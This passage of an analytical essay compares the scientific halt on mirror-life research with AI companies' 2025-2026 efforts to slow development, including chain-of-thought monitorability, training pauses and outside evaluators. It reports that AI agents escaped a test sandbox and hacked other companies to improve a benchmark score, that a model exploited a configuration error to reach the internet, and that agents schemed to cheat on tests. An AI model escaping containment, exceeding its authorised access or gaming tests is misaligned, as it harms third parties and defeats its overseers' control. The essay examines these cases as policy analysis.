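The American rule, dated 20 July 2026, is the strongest of these measures, but it came from a different campaign. It carries out the May 2025 executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research and mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote to the definition. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function work, welcomed the footnote as what many signers of the Science article had wanted. The mirror-life scientists supplied that addition to a ban that other people had already secured for other reasons.

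Eleven days later, writing for RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) proposed a plan in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue that governments can't wait and adapt, because there would be few reliable signs that someone was close to creating mirror life, and it might be impossible to contain the first success. They want the United States to work openly with China above all, to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects someone else of doing so, and to avoid statements that might start a race. They expect that some scientists may pursue it anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk.

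The two American documents are hard to reconcile. The July policy forbids federal funding for life-science research conducted in a "country of concern". Officials had up to 120 days to publish the list of these countries. If China is on it, as seems likely, American scientists will find it harder to do the joint safety work that Kalra and colleagues put first.

### Whether the work has stopped

Two of the mirror-life scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team could tell, all work meant to produce mirror bacteria had stopped. They knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal. Ireland reports that the signers believe the same. These are careful statements from people who know the field well, but the same people asked for the halt, and neither statement is based on an inspection. The summary of RAND's strategy says that some laboratories "have articulated the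 goal" of making a viable mirror cell, but not how many have since dropped it.

There is also no formal moratorium. Ireland saw no sign of one in February 2026, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed because he thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple thing to ask.

An independent group could check part of the claim fairly easily. Laboratories that wanted to build mirror cells before 2024 said so in papers and grant applications, because the goal was attractive then. The group could list these laboratories, ask each what it now does with its staff and equipment, and compare the answers with later publications. No such list appears in the accounts of the halt.

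The American policy also requires disclosure. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report prohibited work paid for by anyone else, and applicants must declare whether a proposal involves dangerous research. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Even at the maximum rate, a researcher who filed one false declaration a year would have about a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of going four years without an audit, and an audit might not uncover the lie. The penalty of up to five years without federal funding may deter people more than the odds of discovery do. But private companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and by the policy's own account, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

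Neither method can detect a change of purpose. A chemist could delete the words "mirror cell" from her application and continue the same experiments with the sincere aim of developing new drugs. The claim that all work meant to produce mirror bacteria has stopped would then be true, but the field's ability to make them would still be growing.

### How sure the danger is

Szostak said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. He was slightly less certain about immune systems, which he expected mirror bacteria to escape "either completely or almost completely". Esvelt thinks the remaining doubts are mostly about which mirror bacterium would be the worst, and that nobody has seriously challenged the main hypothesis.

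Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas who develops synthetic organisms, argued that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. He put the danger at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue because so much is unknown. Other critics point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both.

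The co-hosts of the Singapore meeting support restrictions, but they acknowledge in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that many of the feared effects are extrapolations. Nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism. Other parts of the argument are easier to test. Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The centre has also listed experiments on immune recognition that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell, and Fady thinks a laboratory with some funding shouldn't find them hard. It is a little odd for a field to give up a goal before anyone has done these experiments, but the halt doesn't hinder them, and the results could still change people's minds in either direction.

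People can disagree about how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be and still agree not to make one, because hardly anyone thinks it would be very useful. Suppose that it would bring benefits equal to saving a million lives, and that its escape would kill all eight billion people. The expected harm would exceed the benefit if the chance of that disaster were greater than 1 in 8,000. A biologist who thought the warning was almost certainly wrong could therefore still oppose making it. This may be why, according to a presentation to the US National Academies, "no one argued" at a 2025 conference that the benefits outweighed the risks.

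### Which work should continue

The same reasoning doesn't settle the case of mirror molecules, which have real benefits. The body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them, so they can make long-lasting drugs. Doctors already give some dialysis patients etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Nearly everyone wants such work to continue. An expert roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), stressed the difference between single mirror components and anything that can copy itself, so that rules against self-copying systems don't stifle work on components.

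The mirror ribosome lies between the two. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks a mirror ribosome would bring scientists too close to making a mirror organism. The World Health Organization notes in a question-and-answer document, WHO (2026), that some scientists share her view. The presentation to the National Academies went further and opposed any research aimed at "key enabling technologies".

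Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, would let the work on mirror ribosomes proceed. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he also sees a fundamental gap between them and mirror molecules. He and others have called a broad moratorium on early research premature. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if people used them only outside cells and never took the next step toward mirror organisms.

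Suppose again that a mirror ribosome would save a million lives. Making one would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of the disaster by 1 in 100,000, an expected loss of 80,000 lives, but not if it raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of eight million. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a factor of a hundred, and it depends partly on whether other people would stop at the ribosome. The Singapore co-hosts report no consensus on where to draw the line. They suggest gradually increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. That sounds sensible, but somebody would still have to judge how close each project is.

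### The five conditions

A 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint attributes the halt to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small enough to coordinate, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were open to persuasion. The column uses these conditions to argue that AI developers could not have followed the example.

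Ellington and Zhu show that the field agreed less about the harm than the column implies. It did agree that the organism wasn't worth the risk, which is an easier condition to meet than agreement about the harm. That condition requires a technology with little to offer, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* also describes mirror life that way.

The condition about money holds for mirror bacteria but not for related work on mirror molecules. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 signers, co-founded SynX Therapeutics, which BBC Science Focus describes as exploring mirror proteins. His signature shows that someone with a commercial interest in mirror molecules can still oppose mirror bacteria. Restrictions on the molecules would cost some signers money, but a ban on the bacteria costs their companies nothing and may protect them from a public backlash.

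The community was small enough that one dinner and a chain of introductions reached several key people. But it was small partly because the work was so hard. RAND's researchers describe the relevant materials as globally available and the skills as widely distributed, so the number of people who would have to cooperate is likely to grow.

Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe all funded mirror biology, but they seem to have treated it as science rather than as a competition between states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. That judgement holds only while governments believe that a mirror organism would be useless as a weapon. One motive that worries Kalra and colleagues is the mistaken belief that such an organism could be controlled.

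The last condition, that the pioneers were open to persuasion, nearly restates the result. It explains little about why they stopped unless one could have known it beforehand. There were some signs, since Esvelt had already argued for limits on his own invention, but in 2019 nobody at the Virginia meeting would have stood out as a likely convert. Zhu, who is as much a pioneer of mirror molecules as anyone, remains unpersuaded by the part of the warning that would affect his laboratory.

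One case can't establish what the column suggests, that the work might have continued if any of the five conditions had been missing. Five conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 32 ways, and mirror life is an example of only one. Recombinant DNA is an example of another, because Stanford was seeking a patent while scientists observed the moratorium. Commercial interest evidently doesn't rule out a seven-month pause, though it may well rule out a permanent one.

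### How much was given up

The column also omits how far away success was, which may have mattered more than any of the five conditions. The signers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade off and would need large investment. Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. A scientist who gives up a goal that distant loses an inspiring aim to cite in her grant applications and a small chance of fame late in her career. She can still do most of the work she would have done in the meantime, such as making mirror proteins or building ordinary synthetic cells.

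The sums were small too. Split equally, the NSF grant would have given each of the four researchers $1 million. Myers estimated that it takes about $4 million to shift a single biomedical scientist's work by 30 per cent. If his figure is roughly right for synthetic biologists, these four probably didn't have to shift their work very far, though they may instead have been unusually public-spirited.

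None of this makes the warning less valuable. Scientists give up little by stopping early, which is a good reason to do so. But the case is weak evidence that they would give up something they were about to achieve, and mirror life is getting closer. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that George Church, another of the signers, has pointed to two recent advances that may bring it closer than people expected in 2024. One was a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, made at Adamala's university, that can grow and divide for a few generations. The other came from Church's own laboratory.

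Both advances are in fields that the signers did not propose to restrict, and both have other uses. If the signers decide that some of this work has become too dangerous, they will have to ask their colleagues, and themselves, to stop research that is producing results and attracting money. Funders have so far continued to support research on mirror molecules. The NSF, which paid for the mirror-cell project in 2019, has awarded $400,000 to a researcher at the University of New Mexico for work on mirror DNA, partly on the grounds that it will help scientists understand the threat from mirror life.

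## AI companies and researchers, 2025–2026

Many people who feared advanced AI started companies to build it, whereas biologists who came to fear mirror bacteria stopped trying to make them. People worried about AI helped found DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, which is why Scott Alexander could compare the field to oil companies and environmentalists forming one happy community. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

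Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, entered the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, and was working on AI's risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains why he thought another company would make AI safer. He thinks the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can change how its rivals build it. It can publish safety methods for them to copy and compete with them for staff. When a recruit says she chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says they almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

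If this works, rivals can adopt the practice because they want the researchers, even if their managers think the danger is nonsense. That partly answers Alexander's worry that shame works only on people who can feel it. But a company will do only so much to attract good recruits. It might let in outside inspectors to please them, and would be much less likely to give up a profitable model.

Amodei concedes that a company sets a stronger example when it leads, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that even the best practices are woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

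Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so the dispute rests mostly on judgement. Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience of recruiting, and he has a large stake in the answer. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a public share sale in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. In the experiments on criticism, people were more receptive to insiders largely because they thought the insiders meant well. Founders who warn about AI while selling shares in their AI companies may lose some of that goodwill.

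### Models whose reasoning people can read

Employees of competing companies have also tried to discourage the development of models whose reasoning people can't read. Since 2024 companies have sold reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as an imperfect but unusual opportunity that developers could easily lose.

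The opportunity comes from how most current models work. A model passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and a late layer can send information back to an early one only through the text the model has written. If the stack can carry out 100 steps in a row and a problem needs 1,000, the model has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. Because models learn from human writing, they usually write these results in language that people can follow.

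Engineers could make a model's reasoning unreadable by adopting designs that do long calculations in strings of numbers without putting them into words. They could also keep the words but train the model in ways that make them a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. Developers have ordinary reasons to pursue both kinds of research, such as better or cheaper answers, so they might lose readable reasoning without meaning to.

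Forty-one people wrote the paper, and 22 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, though all of them wrote as individuals. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They said a developer that wanted to use a design without readable reasoning should think about whether to proceed, and should record its decision if it released the model. If readability declined during training, they suggested, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

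This request is much milder than the one about mirror bacteria. Korbak and colleagues accepted that a small loss of readability could be worth a large improvement in a model's behaviour. They also warned that a firm promise to preserve readable reasoning in its present form might rule out better safety methods. So a developer could do everything they asked and still release a model whose reasoning is unreadable. However, a stricter request might have won support from fewer people with authority over training, and nobody knew how much readability was enough.

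Researchers soon began working on the measurement problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes simple tests of whether a reader can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning includes what the reader would need to reach the answer. A developer can run the tests by giving a standard prompt to any capable language model.

By November 2026 OpenAI's leaders wanted developers across the industry to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing certain capability thresholds. They thought the criteria for the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor models, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI also acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A position paper had raised the concern about monitoring sixteen months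 earlier.

It is hard to tell how much the paper persuaded anyone. Pachocki helped write it and also first presented OpenAI's idea for measuring the thresholds, so he may have held the same views throughout. A supporter with that much authority can influence a company's research without convincing the rest of the field. Outside critics could hardly have proposed this norm, because few of them knew enough about how developers train models.

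The request was also easy to meet when Korbak and colleagues made it, since the leading models already wrote their reasoning in words. A better test will come if a design with unreadable reasoning works well. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and such a design would do the same work for 10 per cent less. Keeping the reasoning readable would then cost the company $1 billion a year, and its rivals might not make the same choice.

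### Using AI to build AI

Developers already profit from automating AI research, so it is a harder test of whether they will discourage risky work. In June 2026 two Anthropic employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that Claude, the company's AI model, produced more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own software. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this automation might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

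Anthropic wanted developers to prepare a coordinated way to slow down or pause if that happened, with a means for each to check on the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes this as asking the industry to agree on a brake before it needs one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company was right to warn people but understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

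On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

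*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives as well as ordinary staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi credits the letter's careful wording for this support. People could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one, and "pacing" sounded less drastic than a pause or shutdown. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI endorsed the effort in similarly cautious terms, saying only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

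In their 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, biologists asked everyone, including themselves, to stop two kinds of experiment. The AI employees asked a government to develop tools for slowing one kind of research, and signers could keep automating AI research without breaking a promise. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that insiders were worried, but not that they would give anything up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further, writing beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

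In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that he did not want to halt training.

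He also thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reasonable point about how useful a pause would be, but it also means that he recommended slowing down only when the companies had far more to lose by it than in 2023.

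### Two ways to limit the pace

In November Amodei gave more detail on his proposals, calling for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a trial version, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

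The cost depends on how much the new model would have helped. Researchers can presumably keep using the old one during the wait, so if research goes g times as fast with the new model, a wait of w days sets them back by

w × (1 − 1/g)

days. If the new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, the 14-day wait costs about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If it doubles the speed of research, the figures are 7 and 45 days. A waiting period therefore has most effect when a new model would speed up research a great deal, which is when people worried about runaway progress would most want it. At two weeks, though, the effect is small.

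*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out a weakness in the rule: it exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

OpenAI published its own plan a few hours after Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability a model gave to each word that actually came next, its perplexity over N words is

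exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models went below an agreed perplexity.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model's problem-solving without crossing a threshold, which is presumably one reason OpenAI would also use other tests. The larger difference between the two plans, according to the article, is who decides. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement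 among developers and does not specify who would check that they comply.

Neither company has stopped automating its research. Anthropic had warned about this work and asked for a way to slow it. Five months later, in autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

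### Pauses and withdrawn promises

Companies' promises have not reliably predicted when they will stop. For several years Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A player in Katja Grace's model of a race reasons the same way, holding back only when she expects the others to do so. This may be rational, but the original pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing meant losing ground to competitors.

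On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soon afterwards, he said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

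In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its security, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That month OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

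Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model from November to January. He wanted better alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and better protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his assurance that no incident had prompted the delay.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action | What came before it |
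|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Withdrew its pledge to pause | Concern about competitors |
| July | OpenAI | Paused training | Its agents broke into other companies |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training for 11 days | A research model got access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved a planned release | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | Announced a training delay of at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

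Only Anthropic's delay looks like a response to argument, and even that is doubtful. In September, Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and he mentioned less severe incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic may have had no new incident in November, but he was still responding to the summer's incidents.

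Insiders had spent years arguing about what a dangerous AI system might do, which may explain why people treated the July attack as more than an ordinary security failure. The order of events therefore doesn't show that the arguments were useless. But unlike with a private argument, every company sees a public incident and knows that the others have seen it. Schulman signed the July statement partly to create this kind of common knowledge. In a race where each company would hold back if it expected the others to, a public accident can change several companies' decisions at once.

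After an incident, however, people tend to fix whatever went wrong. During the September pause, OpenAI repaired software, restricted its networks and improved its systems for shutting down models. These repairs may prevent another escape, but they do not make models' reasoning easier to read or slow the automation of research. The company said the pause had a "real competitive cost", and it probably did, but the pause lasted 11 days, about 3 per cent of a year.

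Anthropic's delay of six weeks is longer, and Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it is much less significant relative to the company's own acceleration. Even if all work at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, 46 weeks at twice last year's rate would bring about 77 per cent more progress than a full year at the old rate. Anthropic continued other work during the delay, and Tech Trenches notes that the company released two new models on 9 November.

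Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a reply to StanislavKrym's post. This measure is closer to steering in the strict sense. A supporter who runs a company can redirect its researchers far more cheaply than a funder can redirect university scientists.

### What happened to the promise about evaluators

Access for outside evaluators is a fair test of Amodei's theory that companies will copy one another's good practices. On 12 September Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and within a day Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, without a new law requiring it.

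On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine, among other things, whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

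thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access that its particular assessment needs. He thinks Anthropic has not fully delivered employee-like access either, since both companies have trade secrets to protect. Competition seems to have been very good at spreading the promise and less good at spreading the costly part of it.

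In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### If only some developers slow down

The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors, particularly in China, will do the work instead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, from published ideas, and from seeing which methods work.

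If so, slowing the leader also slows the followers. In the displacement formula, r is the share of abandoned work that others take up, so it would be negative if other people's progress fell too. If 60 per cent of the effort stops and the rest of the field loses a further 6 percentage points because it has less to copy, r is −0.1 and total effort falls by 66 per cent. ChinaTalk expects the effect to be strongest if American companies keep building models but withhold them. Limits on their computing power would reduce their lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

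This argument is more reassuring about a slowdown across the United States than about one company acting alone, because if Anthropic stops for six weeks, Chinese developers can still copy OpenAI and Google. The estimates also depend on how much Chinese developers gain by copying American companies, which outsiders can only infer. China might also invest more in developing its own ideas if it expected to lose its American source.

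The most drastic proposal makes *policy* hard to separate from publicity. *A Frontier AI Company Should Shut Down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a leading company should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make AI safe. The essay disputes the common reply that someone else would build the same thing, on the grounds that the announcement might change what other people do. But a company can make such an announcement only once, and its researchers would soon need new jobs. If many of them joined rivals, r could be close to 1 unless governments acted on the warning. Similar replacement has happened in the life sciences, where newcomers readily entered the subfields of leading scientists who had died.

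### A conditional pledge

In *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, the writer suggested a way for researchers to slow AI without waiting for their employers. Each researcher would promise to stop improving AI capabilities for some number of months if enough colleagues at the leading companies promised the same. Participants could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. The writer took the idea partly from the halt on mirror bacteria research.

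*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a pledge whose organisers would first survey researchers to find out what terms they would accept. The organisers would then set up a website where researchers signed with their real names and proved where they worked. Until the pledge reached its trigger, the site would keep the names secret and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company.

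Frédéric Joliot declined to keep quiet about fission in 1939 partly because he had no assurance that everyone else would. A conditional pledge would deal with that problem, since nobody has to stop until many others have promised to, but it can't ensure that people keep their promises. If only 60 per cent of signers actually stopped, the organisers would need about 1,670 pledges to get 1,000 people to stop, and each signer would have to guess how reliable the others were.

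The personal risks are also considerable. People who walk out may lose their jobs, and their names become public just when employers would most like to know them. Many researchers at American companies come from abroad, and those on certain visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China might face scrutiny from their government. Even the July statement, which required no sacrifice from its signers, had 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134 on its first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). If almost a quarter of the signers wanted anonymity for that, many would hesitate to promise to stop work.

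One reader replied that AI progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The reader also estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need support from those developers' employees too. The writer accepted that researchers' power to slow the field might be declining. If models write most of the code and then take over more of the research, a company will lose less when its researchers stop work.

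The writer could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who could. Even a failed attempt would show how many researchers would make sacrifices because of their concerns, whereas surveys measure only what they believe. The writer points out that if hardly anyone signed, legislators would have less reason to leave restraint to the industry.

### Pressure from outside

Campaigners asked for a pause well before company leaders did. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in 2023, but the companies went on building larger models. By 2026 the technology was more dangerous and accidents had happened, so any greater success company leaders had is weak evidence that they were more persuasive than the campaigners. Amodei linked to the 2023 letter in his September essay to explain why he had disagreed with it.

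Legislators have pointed to the same accidents. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws cite agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked companies, and call these events "a warning shot to us all". They published the statement in early September, after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Outsiders who want to restrain AI developers often depend on those developers for evidence, which is a good argument for laws that require disclosure.

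A law can require a company to write a risk report, but thezvi doubts that anyone could specify the contents precisely enough to stop an unwilling company from evading the purpose. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and kept its own policy alongside it. Independent audits would help, depending on who did them.

On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation can make companies more careful, but it is too early to tell whether this one has changed their research. The commission also enforces competition law, which may limit what supporters can do together. Amodei says that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because an agreement to hold back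 products can look like a cartel.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules mostly concern sensitive uses, such as hiring, and would not have limited the pace of research. Still, the delay shows that legislators can withdraw or soften a restraint under pressure, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

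Some of the best evidence that Anthropic's training delay was real comes from its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't see when training begins, but Tech Trenches found that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. On the day Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, the shares rose by 15.9 per cent, though index funds also had to buy them that day.
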